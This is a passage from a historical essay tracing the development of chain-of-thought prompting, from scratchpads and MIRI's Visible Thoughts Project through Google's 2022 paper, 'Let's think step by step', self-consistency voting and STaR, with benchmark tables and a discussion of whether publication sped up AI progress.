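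Nye and colleagues, however, cite neither Ling nor Cobbe. They mostly cite research on teaching neural networks to execute programs, which suggests that they came to written steps through that work. Some researchers still regard scratchpads and chains of thought as different techniques. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, separates them on the ground that a scratchpad explicitly stores intermediate values for later steps to reuse. The difference is small, since the model reads back its own text in both cases.

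The scratchpad paper also contains an early public proposal for something like a reasoning model. Nye and colleagues, discussing future work, called it "a clear next step" to have models learn to use the scratchpad without examples to copy, and suggested reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The general plan was therefore public almost three years before OpenAI announced o1.

The proposal differed from later practice in that the reward would shrink as the scratchpad got longer. That made sense for the paper's models, which could write only 512 tokens at a time, but it would have discouraged the long chains of thought that reasoning models produce. Nye and colleagues did not try the idea. In a 2025 lecture, *LLM Reasoning*, Zhou grouped all three early papers under fine-tuning on human solutions, and judged that this approach generalizes poorly and gains little from scale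 compared with reinforcement learning.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, became interested in written steps through AI Dungeon. On 29 November 2021, it offered $200,000 in prizes for interactive stories annotated with the narrator's thoughts, and a further $1 million to anyone who could produce them on a larger scale (MIRI, 2021). It planned to use the stories to train a model such as GPT-3 to write down its thoughts before each piece of the story.

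In MIRI's sample, the player is a new student at a magical academy who hears a distant shout. The annotated thoughts record that a student called Morven has just found a zombie and will attack it with fire, and that the player's friend Lior recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. In the next passage, Lior says the shout sounded like Morven and hopes nobody is about to set the academy on fire. MIRI wanted the thoughts to shape the text that followed them, rather than to be explanations added afterwards.

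The training was meant to make models easier to understand. If it worked, a person could read the thoughts to predict where the story was going, and edit them to change the story. MIRI hypothesized that such models would be "perhaps also more capable, though this is not the goal". Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, thought the training might make stories more coherent and consistent. He also pointed out that the method would have to work beyond stories to be useful for safety, which means any gain in capability might extend beyond stories too.

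MIRI's policy was to try projects like this privately first, and to go ahead only if the benefit to safety outweighed the likely boost to capabilities. It tried this one privately in mid-2021, before OpenAI or Google had published, but the work went too slowly. Soares gave that as one reason for going public. He also said that others were publishing related results and that he expected the gains in capability to be "relatively modest".

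This is a rare documented case of people holding back the idea because it might speed up AI progress. They kept quiet for a few months, which probably delayed nobody, since the teams at OpenAI and Google didn't need MIRI's help. Soares may have been right that a collection of annotated stories would do little for capabilities. But if Ward and colleagues are right that written reasoning has produced most of the progress since GPT-4, "relatively modest" was far too low an estimate of its effect in general.

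One of the related results was probably an experiment by EleutherAI, the collective that Gwern credits with rediscovering the technique. Its researchers gave GPT-3 ten examples of nested arithmetic, such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, with either every step written out or only the answer. On the easiest problems, GPT-3 got 66% right with steps and 15% without. Replacing the steps with blank spaces did not help, and Wei and colleagues later found much the same with dots.

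The steps made almost no difference on MathQA, and GPT-3 stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing. MathQA is a set of word problems drawn partly from the dataset of Ling and colleagues, and EleutherAI suspected its written solutions were too noisy and skipped too much of the reasoning. Someone who tried the technique only on those problems could reasonably have concluded that it didn't work, which is another reason to think a clean dataset like GSM8K mattered.

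MIRI never got its dataset. Each story was to have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, which would take a skilled writer roughly two months, and the full collection of 100 would have taken some 20 years of work. In March 2023 MIRI replaced the $20,000 prize for each story with a rate of $10 per step, and that October it stopped recruiting writers. By the time MIRI closed the project, anyone could get a model to write out its thoughts with a prompt. MIRI explained in its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that the field had moved on, and that a dataset worth having in 2022 was not necessarily still useful more than two years later.

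## Google's chain-of-thought paper of January 2022

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google reported almost exactly the experiment missing from OpenAI's paper. They put a few worked solutions in the prompts of large models and counted how many more problems the models solved than when the same examples gave only answers.

### Eight worked examples

The researchers wrote eight simple problems and their solutions by hand. In one, there are 9 computers at first, and somebody adds 5 more on each of 4 days. The solution is that 5 × 4 = 20 computers were added, so there are now 9 + 20 = 29. They stopped at eight because the model they started with could take in only 1,024 tokens.

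The researchers used the same eight examples for four of the paper's five sets of maths problems. For the fifth set, AQuA, they took four solutions from the dataset. AQuA is a multiple-choice algebra dataset that Ling and colleagues published in 2017.

They tested three families of models, each in several sizes: LaMDA, which Google had built for conversation, OpenAI's GPT-3, and PaLM, Google's largest language model. These are some of the scores on GSM8K:

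| Model | Weights | Correct without steps | Correct with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The largest LaMDA more than doubled its score but still got six out of seven problems wrong. The largest PaLM narrowly beat OpenAI's best system, which had scored 55% using a fine-tuned GPT-3, a verifier and thousands of written solutions. Wei and colleagues later added results for Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, whose score rose from 19.7% to 63.1% with chain-of-thought prompting. Google had thus shown that OpenAI could beat PaLM's result by adding eight examples to the prompt of a model it already owned.

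Chain-of-thought prompting helped most on problems that need several operations. On MultiArith, a set of such problems, it raised GPT-3's accuracy from 33.8% to 91.7%. On problems that need only one operation, GPT-3's accuracy fell slightly, from 90.9% to 88.8%.

The results on AQuA were less encouraging. The largest PaLM scored 35.8% with reasoning steps, about the same as the 36.4% that Ling's small network had scored five years earlier, and the largest LaMDA did worse with steps than without them.

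The researchers also tried tasks without arithmetic. In one, a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. The largest LaMDA was right 49% of the time without reasoning steps, about the same as guessing, and 99.6% with them. The task is similar to the parity problem that a Twitter user had tried on GPT-3 in July 2020. On a test of whether sentences about sport are plausible, PaLM's score rose from 80.5% to 95.4% when it used steps, while an unaided sports enthusiast scored 84%.

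### How large a model has to be

Wei and colleagues concluded that reasoning steps help only in models with about 100 billion weights. All seven models they tested with fewer than 10 billion weights did worse on GSM8K with the steps than without them.

The threshold in their own results is somewhat lower and varies with the task. The 62-billion-weight PaLM tripled its score on GSM8K and went from 7.3% to 73.7% on MultiArith. Even the 8-billion-weight PaLM improved on MultiArith, from 4.2% to 15.8%. Factors other than size also mattered. GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA are similar in size, but GPT-3 gained 31 percentage points on GSM8K and LaMDA gained 8. The GPT-3 tested was text-davinci-002, a later version that OpenAI had apparently trained further to follow instructions, so its 46.9% is a poor guide to what AI Dungeon players could have got in 2020. LaMDA's 14.3% is probably a better guide.

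Still, the threshold suggests that the effect would have been hard to find much before GPT-3. The largest language model announced before then was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, in February 2020, with 17 billion weights. Wei and colleagues tested a Google model of about that size, UL2, and chain-of-thought prompting raised its GSM8K score only from 4.1% to 4.4%. A researcher who tried the idea on word problems in 2019 would most likely have seen no gain, or a loss, and dropped it.

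Google's paper came 20 months after the GPT-3 paper of May 2020. Hobbyists found the trick in the first two of those months, but for most of the rest, only people with access to GPT-3 or a job at one of a few companies could test it properly. More people would soon be able to. Meta shared a model of GPT-3's size with researchers in May 2022, and the open collaboration BigScience released another, BLOOM, that July. If Google had kept its result private, each such release would have made the effect easier to discover by accident.

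The threshold applies to prompting. Nye and colleagues trained far smaller models on scratchpads, and these models learned to add because the training taught them what a small model could not learn from eight examples in a prompt.

### Three other explanations

A prompt with worked solutions differs from an ordinary one in several ways, and any of them might cause the improvement. Wei and colleagues therefore tested three altered prompts. The table gives the results for the largest LaMDA on GSM8K, MAWPS (a collection of easier word problems that includes MultiArith), and the coin flips.

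| What the model wrote | GSM8K | MAWPS | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 6.5% | 43.2% | 49.0% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% | 50.1% | Not reported |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% | 41.3% | 50.7% |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1% | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3% | 57.9% | 99.6% |

Writing only the equation gave about half the benefit of writing out the steps on the easier problems and none on GSM8K, which suggests that steps don't help only because they contain the right equation. In one of the paper's examples, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table-tennis session and 25% more in the next 20. To write a single equation for the total, the model has to understand the whole problem at once. With steps, it can first work out that the second score is 5 and then add it to 4.

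Part of the benefit comes from simpler calculations. The largest LaMDA got 83% of calculations right when they had one operation, 36% when they had two and 9.5% when they had three. Doing three operations one at a time, at 83% each, would give the right result about 57% of the time. To test whether this explained the whole benefit, the researchers used a calculator to do the arithmetic for both the equation-only and the full-working prompts. The two then did equally well on four sets of easy problems. Full working was clearly better on MultiArith and GSM8K, so writing out the steps must also help the model understand what the problem is asking.

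The dots were a test of whether the model just needs more computation before it answers, and they had no effect. This rules out extra computation as the explanation for the models tested. But these models had never had a reason to learn to use a row of dots, so the result does not prove that a model could never learn to.

The last alternative explanation was that worked solutions help the model draw on relevant knowledge from its training. If so, reasoning placed after the answer in the examples should help as much as reasoning placed before it, since the prompt contains the same text either way. But only reasoning placed before the answer helped.

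These controls are good, and they are the clearest difference between the paper and the posts of 2020. The hobbyists had offered similar explanations but had no way to choose between them.

### Fifty right answers and fifty wrong ones

The researchers also checked the reasoning in 50 GSM8K problems drawn at random from those the largest LaMDA got right. It was correct in 48. One of the two exceptions concerned 36 sunbathing penguins, of which a third go for a swim and another third go into a cave to eat. The model worked out that each group has 12 penguins and then gave 12 as its answer, without subtracting the two groups from the total. The correct answer, the number of penguins left, happens to be 12 as well.

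They then read 50 chains of thought that led to wrong answers. Nearly half needed only a small correction:

| What was wrong | Share of the 50 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only a sum | 8% | 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 (it is 600) |
| A wrong number in an otherwise sound solution | 16% | Multiplying hours a week by dollars an hour instead of by weeks |
| One missing step | 22% | Finding that a second recipe has 40 instructions and forgetting to add the 20 in the first |
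| The understanding of the problem, or the logic | 54% | Splitting 110 coins into 80 silver and 30 gold when there should be 30 more gold than silver |

A similar check on PaLM suggested that going from 62 billion to 540 billion weights fixed many of the missing steps and misunderstandings.

The count of 48 out of 50 is less impressive than it looks, because LaMDA solved only about one GSM8K problem in seven, presumably the easier ones. The researchers also pointed out that it is hard to reach the right number by accident, and that correct answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions came from bad reasoning much more often. They left open whether sound written steps fully explain how the model reached its answer.

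For arithmetic, though, the finding had a practical use. If a right answer nearly always comes with sound reasoning, a program can pick out good chains of thought by checking only the answers. Training a model on its own reasoning depends on this kind of automatic selection.

### What changed after January

The paper's best-known figures come from later versions, which added results from PaLM, a model Google announced in April 2022. The first version relied on the 137-billion-weight model and used GPT-3 as an extra check in an appendix. With chain-of-thought prompting, the 137-billion-weight model scored 14.8% on GSM8K, or 19.5% with a calculator.

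The first version also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same model, using a calculator in both cases. Prompting with eight handwritten examples gave 19.5%, while fine-tuning on all of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems gave 31.0%. Fine-tuning on only the 4,080 problems with at most three operations gave 20.5%. The eight examples therefore worked about as well as 4,000 worked solutions, but a company that already had the full set of solutions would still have done better to train on them.

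The January 2022 version of the paper showed that a simple prompting technique more than doubled a very low score. By spring, Google had applied the technique to PaLM, a model four times the size, and set a record. If Google had published only the first version, the technique might have spread more slowly, because the PaLM result made it hard to ignore and few organisations could have trained a model that large.

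A smaller correction, concerning the penguins, raised the number of lucky answers among the 50 from one to two, though the appendix still gives the old count. Wei and colleagues thank a reader, Sid Maxwell, for finding a mistake in the original error analysis.

The revised paper credits Ling and colleagues with pioneering written rationales for word problems, and describes its contribution as combining two existing ideas, intermediate steps and few-shot prompting. It does not claim that its authors were the first to get a model to reason by prompting.

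The paper's account of earlier work is incomplete. Wei and colleagues describe the scratchpad paper as work on running programs and don't mention that Nye and colleagues had also improved results by putting a few examples in the prompt. They cite Reynolds and McDonell, who had published a prompt for splitting a problem into steps a year earlier, but only to show that results vary with a prompt's wording. They also don't mention AI Dungeon.

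### What publication added

The paper's technical novelty was modest. Nye and colleagues had already prompted models for steps on polynomials and small programs, and Latitude had prompted for a reason before the answer. Wei and colleagues prompted for steps in ordinary language on a wide range of tasks. Ordinary language can in principle describe the solution to any problem that people solve by talking it through.

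Publication also gave the technique a name. The researchers chose "chain of thought" over "explanation" because explanations usually come after an answer. The name caught on quickly. By December 2022, the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) attributed chain-of-thought prompting to Wei and colleagues and treated the scratchpad as a forerunner, although it noted that Nye's team had tried few-shot prompting too. A few months later, *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gave the technique its own section. People working on inner monologues, scratchpads and rationales now had one term to search for.

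The paper also settled whether the effect was real. Readers of Robertson's 2020 post had failed to reproduce it and did not know why. Wei and colleagues printed their prompts in full and showed that the exact wording hardly mattered. Two other members of the team wrote their own solutions to the same eight problems, and the largest LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% with those, against 14.3% with the originals. Examples taken at random from GSM8K's training problems gave 12.6% to 12.7%. These scores are 1.9 to 2.7 times the 6.5% the model got without steps.

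If nearly any set of worked examples will do, the idea was not hard to find, because anyone who put a few into the prompt of a large enough model would have seen the effect at the first attempt. Large models, clean sets of problems and reasons to make the comparison had been scarce. By January 2022 several companies had such models and problems, and someone else would probably have published something similar within the year.

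Google then gave the result far more publicity than a research paper normally gets. Wei and Zhou (2022) presented it on the company's research blog on 11 May, in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*. *Chain of thought reasoning*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, lists the paper and the blog alongside the keynote from that month's I/O, Google's annual developer conference. For the general public, Google's *Understanding the world through language* compared the technique to algebra homework, where pupils have to show their working. An anonymous screenshot of a wolf spirit doing sums could not get this much publicity. Executives and investors who would never read a paper on prompting could now hear about the technique from one of the world's largest companies.

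Nothing suggests that the researchers saw a reason not to publish. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for its main programme in 2022. Wei and colleagues answered in the conference's checklist that they expected no negative effects on society. By contrast, two months before the first version appeared, MIRI had been weighing whether a small collection of annotated stories might speed up AI too much.

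### PaLM and Flan-PaLM

Google quickly put the technique to use. In April 2022, Chowdhery and colleagues introduced PaLM and reported, as one of their main results, that it scored 58% on GSM8K with eight worked examples and a calculator. They compared this with the 60% that children aged 9 to 12 had scored on OpenAI's sample.

The technique also made PaLM's size look like a better investment. Going from 62 billion to 540 billion weights raised the GSM8K score by about 8 percentage points without steps and by 27 with them. But the 62-billion-weight PaLM with steps scored 29.9%, well above the 17.9% of the largest PaLM without them, so on this test eight examples with steps improved the score more than a nearly ninefold increase in size did. A company deciding whether to pay for a bigger model could conclude either that it could save money by prompting a smaller one well, or that it could expect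 much more from a larger one than ordinary tests had suggested.

By October 2022 Google had moved from prompting back to training. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung, Hou, Longpre and colleagues, including Zhou and Jason Wei, fine-tuned PaLM on 1,836 tasks phrased as instructions. Nine of the datasets contained written chains of thought. They included GSM8K's training solutions and AQuA, so Ling's rationales were now used to train a model large enough to learn from them. Wei joined OpenAI a few months after the paper came out.

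The resulting model, Flan-PaLM, beat PaLM by an average of 9.4 percentage points across the researchers' tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 75.2% when it wrote several chains of thought for each question and gave the most common answer. PaLM had scored 69.3% answering directly, so the gain combines the effects of the fine-tuning, the chains of thought and choosing the most common answer.

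Fine-tuning PaLM only on tasks with short, direct answers made it worse at problems that need written steps. Adding the nine chain-of-thought datasets reversed the loss and left the model better than before, with no harm to its direct answers. Developers turning base models into assistants therefore had a reason to include written reasoning in the training data, because leaving it out risked losing an ability the base model already had.

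This training still taught the models to imitate solutions that people had written, without rewarding correct answers. Fine-tuning the largest model took only about 0.2% of the computation used to pre-train it. Google did not release PaLM's weights, but it gave the same training to its smaller T5 models and published those for anyone to download.

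## The "Let's think step by step" paper of May 2022

Four months after Google's paper, a group based mostly at the University of Tokyo found that a model could reason in steps without worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question. The same sentence worked for many kinds of problem, so users no longer had to write examples for each kind.

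### One sentence and a second prompt

The method uses two prompts. TechTalks' *Large language models might reason* (2022), which includes an interview with Takeshi Kojima, gives the example of Joe, who throws 25 punches a minute in a fight of five three-minute rounds. The first prompt contains the question and "Let's think step by step", and the model continues by calculating 75 punches in three minutes and 375 in five rounds. The second prompt repeats this text and adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model outputs 375. Few-shot prompts don't need the second prompt because their examples also show the model how to end its answer.

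With "Let's think step by step" in the prompt, text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues had tested, solved 78.7% of the MultiArith problems, compared with 17.7% without it. Its GSM8K score rose to 40.7%, almost four times the 10.4% it got from the question alone. These scores were higher than those from prompts with eight examples that gave only answers, but lower than the 93.0% and 48.7% from prompts with eight worked examples. On GSM8K, the sentence also raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model from 12.5% to 43.0%.

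The phrase did not help with easy questions. On AddSub, a set of simple additions and subtractions, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.6%, and on a test of common sense it fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model's reasoning put the car in a child's room and the room in a house, and its answer was "house" rather than "child's room". Kojima described this kind of failure to TechTalks as overthinking. It also happened in arithmetic. On a question about a restaurant bill where seven adults pay $5 each and eight children eat free, the model correctly reached $35 and then added the eight children to get $43.

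Two of the paper's other large gains depended heavily on the wording of the second prompt. When that prompt ended with the plainer "The answer is", adding "Let's think step by step" lowered accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 54.3% to 52.3%. The reported rise from 12.7% to 54.8% started from a score far worse than guessing. On coin flips, the plainer ending cut the gain from 78.6 percentage points to 34.0. The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K hardly depended on the wording.

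### Which sentences work

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith's 600 problems. These are some of the results:

| Phrase added to the question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
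| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| Nothing | 17.7% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

The misleading and irrelevant phrases show that adding arbitrary text is not enough. Among the phrases that encourage reasoning, the exact choice matters less than the paper's fame suggests. With "First," the model solved only about eight fewer problems than with the best phrase, a gap that could easily be chance. The fourth phrase, Reynolds and McDonell's from 2021, gives nearly nine-tenths of the improvement. Kojima guessed that simpler wording works better because models do best when left to reason freely, but told TechTalks that this was only a hypothesis.

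Worked examples were more sensitive to subject matter. Wei and colleagues had found that nearly any set of worked maths problems would do, but when Kojima and colleagues used worked common-sense questions instead, text-davinci-002 scored only 27.0% on MultiArith, far below its score with "Let's think step by step".

### How Kojima found it

Kojima was a doctoral student who had studied international relations and economics and worked as an engineer at an airline. He told TechTalks that he started from sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) and thought a model might do better if it first did an intermediate task, such as summarising the text.

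According to an interview on his laboratory's website, Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab's *Behind the scenes of LLM research attracting worldwide attention* (2024), a colleague posted Google's January paper in the group's chat. Kojima read it, was shocked, and decided to try to get the same result without examples. He first designed elaborate procedures by hand, but they failed one after another. When he had nothing left to try, he thought of letting the model work out the procedure for itself, and the sentence "Let's think step by step" came to mind. Writing the paper took a month or two.

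This is direct testimony that one publication led to another, which we lack for the supposed link between AI Dungeon and Google. Jason Wei and Denny Zhou, Google researchers who co-wrote the January paper, also helped with the follow-up by supporting its experiments on PaLM, which outsiders could not use.

### Reception among users and on LessWrong

News of the paper spread quickly through Aran Komatsuzaki's tweet of 25 May 2022, which quoted the sentence and gave the four headline scores. The paper had more than 2,000 citations by May 2024, according to the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab interview.

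People who already used GPT-3 treated the sentence as new. In *Zero-shot perfection with Prompt "Let's think step by step"*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person who had been using a second prompt to ask GPT-3 to explain each answer was pleased to save tokens. The second prompt put the explanation after the answer, where Wei and colleagues had found that it didn't help. Another user got the right answer to a word problem only after rewording it and seeing two wrong answers. Others asked for the meaning of life and for advice on how a shy teenager might ask out a classmate. If hobbyists had discussed the technique widely since 2020, as Gwern reports, the discussion had not reached all of OpenAI's users.

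In a post titled *Impact of "Let's think step by step" is all you need*, a LessWrong user asked how much the result mattered. The user took it as a sign that models benefit from using their own text as a workspace, and asked whether any large model could reason for as long as it needed before answering. That comes close to describing o1, which OpenAI announced more than two years later. A moderator later noted that the site had probably failed to approve the post, so few people can have seen it at the time.

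A reader who did reply had tried the sentence on GPT-J, a free model with 6 billion weights. One of its two developers was Komatsuzaki, whose tweet had publicised the sentence. The test problem was to work out how long James takes to drive to work at 50 miles an hour, if his car does 30 miles to the gallon and he then pays $6 to refill the tank at $2.40 a gallon. (The answer is an hour and a half.) GPT-J failed at least ten times. The reader then tried the paper's own example, and GPT-J once reached the right number, 375, by making up three numbers and adding them. The reader concluded that GPT-J was worse at maths than GPT-3. Kojima and colleagues had also found that the sentence didn't help GPT-J, whose MultiArith score stayed at about 2.5%. As with the commenters who couldn't reproduce Robertson's results, somebody testing the idea on the wrong model would have thought it worthless.

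One neglected post is weak evidence of what LessWrong's readers thought in general, but it shows that someone could see what the result implied, write about it where the people most worried about AI progress could read it, and get almost no discussion.

### Two years for one sentence

OpenAI had posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, almost exactly two years earlier. Thousands of people could have tried "Let's think step by step" in that time, and it takes two seconds to type, but no one had measured its effect.

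Part of the reason is that the GPT-3 of 2020 responded to it much less. Kojima and colleagues ran three versions of the largest GPT-3 on MultiArith:

| Version | Question alone | With the sentence | Eight examples, answers only | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | 3.3% | 19.0% | 8.1% | 44.3% |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0% | 47.8% | 14.0% | 36.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 78.7% | 33.7% | 93.0% |

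With the original model, adding the sentence raised the score almost sixfold, but four in five answers were still wrong. A hobbyist who tried it on a handful of problems could easily have missed the improvement. OpenAI trained the two later versions to follow instructions, and the second version's training data ran to June 2021, so nobody could have used it in 2020. Gwern cites InstructGPT, the family that includes both versions, as an example of a model that picked up step-by-step working from fine-tuning. Kojima and colleagues disagreed because OpenAI's description of the training mentioned nothing specific to multi-step reasoning, though they acknowledged that OpenAI had not published the full details.

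The last column is harder to dismiss, because eight worked examples raised the original GPT-3's score on MultiArith from 8.1% to 44.3%. MultiArith had been public since 2015. If the model that OpenAI offered under that name in 2022 was the one it had released in 2020, anyone with access could have shown this fivefold gain in the summer of 2020 without GSM8K, a larger model or any training.

People lacked a reason to look for such a prompt. Gwern recalls in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that people scoffed at the GPT-3 paper because a model over a hundred times larger than its predecessor had brought only moderate gains on benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly required an immediate answer, and low scores gave little hint that a different prompt would do better. Even Wei and colleagues, who knew that written steps helped, reported no results for prompts without examples, the simplest option,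 which Kojima later tried.

A discovery can therefore be "easy to find" because it is easy to test or because people are likely to think of testing it. This one took very little effort to test, and since several quite different phrases work, anyone who tried a few would probably have found one. Few people thought of trying because few suspected that GPT-3 could do better. The January paper changed that, and a student with no privileged access to Google's models then made the discovery in less than four months. Keeping the January paper private would probably have delayed the May paper, though perhaps not for long, since Kojima was already experimenting with intermediate tasks and a working phrase was in print.

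In the note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak instead treats the episode as a case study in AI risk, because a publicly released model proved much more capable than people had thought a year and a half earlier. If that can happen, pre-release tests may not reliably show what a model can do.

### Reasoning without a prompt

Both 2022 papers left open whether the prompt teaches a model to reason or brings out an ability it already has. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) tested this by giving base models only the question and changing how the software picks tokens. A common method, greedy decoding, takes the most likely token every time. Wang and Zhou instead started ten answers, one from each of the ten most likely first tokens, and continued each greedily.

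In one question, Kylar wants to buy 16 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second glass costs 60% of that. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM 2 immediately gave the wrong answer, $60. When it started from the tenth most likely first token instead, it began "We can calculate the price of 16 glasses", worked through the discount and reached the right answer, $64.

To pick out such answers automatically, the researchers measured the model's confidence. For each token of the final answer, they subtracted the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely, then averaged the differences. The wrong answer, $60, scored 0.029, and the right answer, $64, scored 0.994. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the highest-scoring of the ten answers contained written steps.

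Choosing the most confident of ten answers raised the largest PaLM 2 model's score on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of a version that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Ordinary random sampling helped far less, because the first token nearly always led straight to an answer. The prompt "Let's think step by step" scored higher than either method, at 75.1%, and needed only one answer. On Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, choosing the most confident answer worked better than the prompt, scoring 25.1% compared with 17.5%, while greedy decoding scored 9.9%.

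The base model, then, already had the ability to do grade-school maths, and the sentence mainly made the model likely to use it. This supports Gwern's guess about why models don't show their working unasked. It also matters for later training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen good reasoning that a model sometimes produces.

Correct chains were common when a problem took one or two steps but hard to find when it took three or more. With two coin flips, the method raised accuracy from 70% to 94%, but with four it reached only 55%, barely above guessing. PaLM 2 wrote out the flips but lost track of which side was up. Wang and Zhou concluded that worked examples do teach the model a procedure on such artificial tasks. They also tested only models from 2023 and 2024, whose training text could have included step-by-step solutions posted after the 2022 papers. The results therefore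 can't show how much of this ability GPT-3 had in 2020.

### What the sentence is worth now

By 2025, asking for steps brought much smaller gains. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a 2025 report from the Wharton business school, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. They asked each of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry 25 times per prompt.

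Among ordinary models, the request raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by only 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, a difference that could be due to chance. It also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right all 25 times fell by 17.2%, because writing out steps sometimes introduced mistakes on questions the model otherwise answered correctly. Answers took 35% to 600% longer.

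Reasoning models gained almost nothing from being asked to think step by step. The request raised performance by 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and answers took 20% to 80% longer. Even ordinary models often wrote out some reasoning when Meincke and colleagues didn't tell them whether to do so.

Some models write out their reasoning even when told not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer and never show working. About a third of the answers were long anyway, and on maths questions most long answers contained real reasoning. To get a direct answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the reply and cut the model off after 16 more tokens.

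The difference was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode off. On competition maths, asking for steps raised its score by 2.7 percentage points over asking for the answer alone, and by 16.0 points over the forced answers. Written steps still helped it considerably, but it wrote most of them without the prompt. Ariel and colleagues found the same problem in 16 of 20 published comparisons, where nothing had stopped the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answers.

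## Academic follow-up: from prompting to training on the model's own reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting helps a model only while the prompt is in use. To make the benefit permanent, developers have to train the model on good chains of thought, which OpenAI had paid people to write. By the end of March 2022, two months after Google's chain-of-thought paper, researchers had published a way to have the model write its own.

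### Forty answers and a vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used the January paper's prompts unchanged but had the model answer each question 40 times. The software picked tokens partly at random, so each chain of thought took a different course. The researchers then ignored the chains and took the most common final answer. In their example about a woman who sells eggs, two chains reach $18 by different routes, while a third contains a mistake and ends with another figure. All eight authors worked at Google, and six had co-written the January paper.

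The vote works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so mistaken chains tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, it raised the score of the largest PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% and of OpenAI's Codex from 60.1% to 78.0%. Smaller models gained less. UL2, with 20 billion weights, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On AQuA, where PaLM with written steps had done no better than Ling's small network of 2017, the vote raised PaLM's score from 35.8% to 48.3%.

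With PaLM or Codex, voting easily beat OpenAI's 2021 verifier system. Voting needs no verifier and no training, but it takes 40 times as much computation as a single answer and works only where answers can match exactly. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to chains to which the model assigned higher probability, but this made almost no difference because right and wrong chains had similar probabilities.

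OpenAI's verifier already chose among 100 answers from a model, so drawing many answers was not new. Anyone with the January prompts and access to a large model could have tried picking the most common answer, so keeping the voting paper private would probably have delayed others only slightly. Voting mattered for training because it gave researchers a rough way to tell which answers were right without an answer key.

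### The Self-Taught Reasoner

The same month, a group at Stanford University used a model's chains of thought to train it. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, described a method that needs many questions with known answers but only a few written solutions:

1. Put about ten worked examples in the prompt and have the model write a chain of thought and an answer for each training question.
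2. Keep the chains that end in the right answer.
3. Where the model failed, mark the right answer in the prompt as a hint and have the model try again. If the new chain reaches that answer, keep the chain but remove the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the collected chains.
5. Use the fine-tuned model to write new chains, and repeat until the scores stop rising.

Without hints, the model learns nothing from the questions it can't yet solve, and progress eventually stops. The hint is the correct answer, because explaining a known answer is easier than finding one. One example in the prompt asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, marks "grocery cart" as correct, and explains that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout. The researchers then removed the hint and trained the model on its own explanations as though it had found them without help.

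They started from GPT-J, the free model with 6 billion weights, and tested it on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each:

| How GPT-J learned the task | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt only | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers without steps | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

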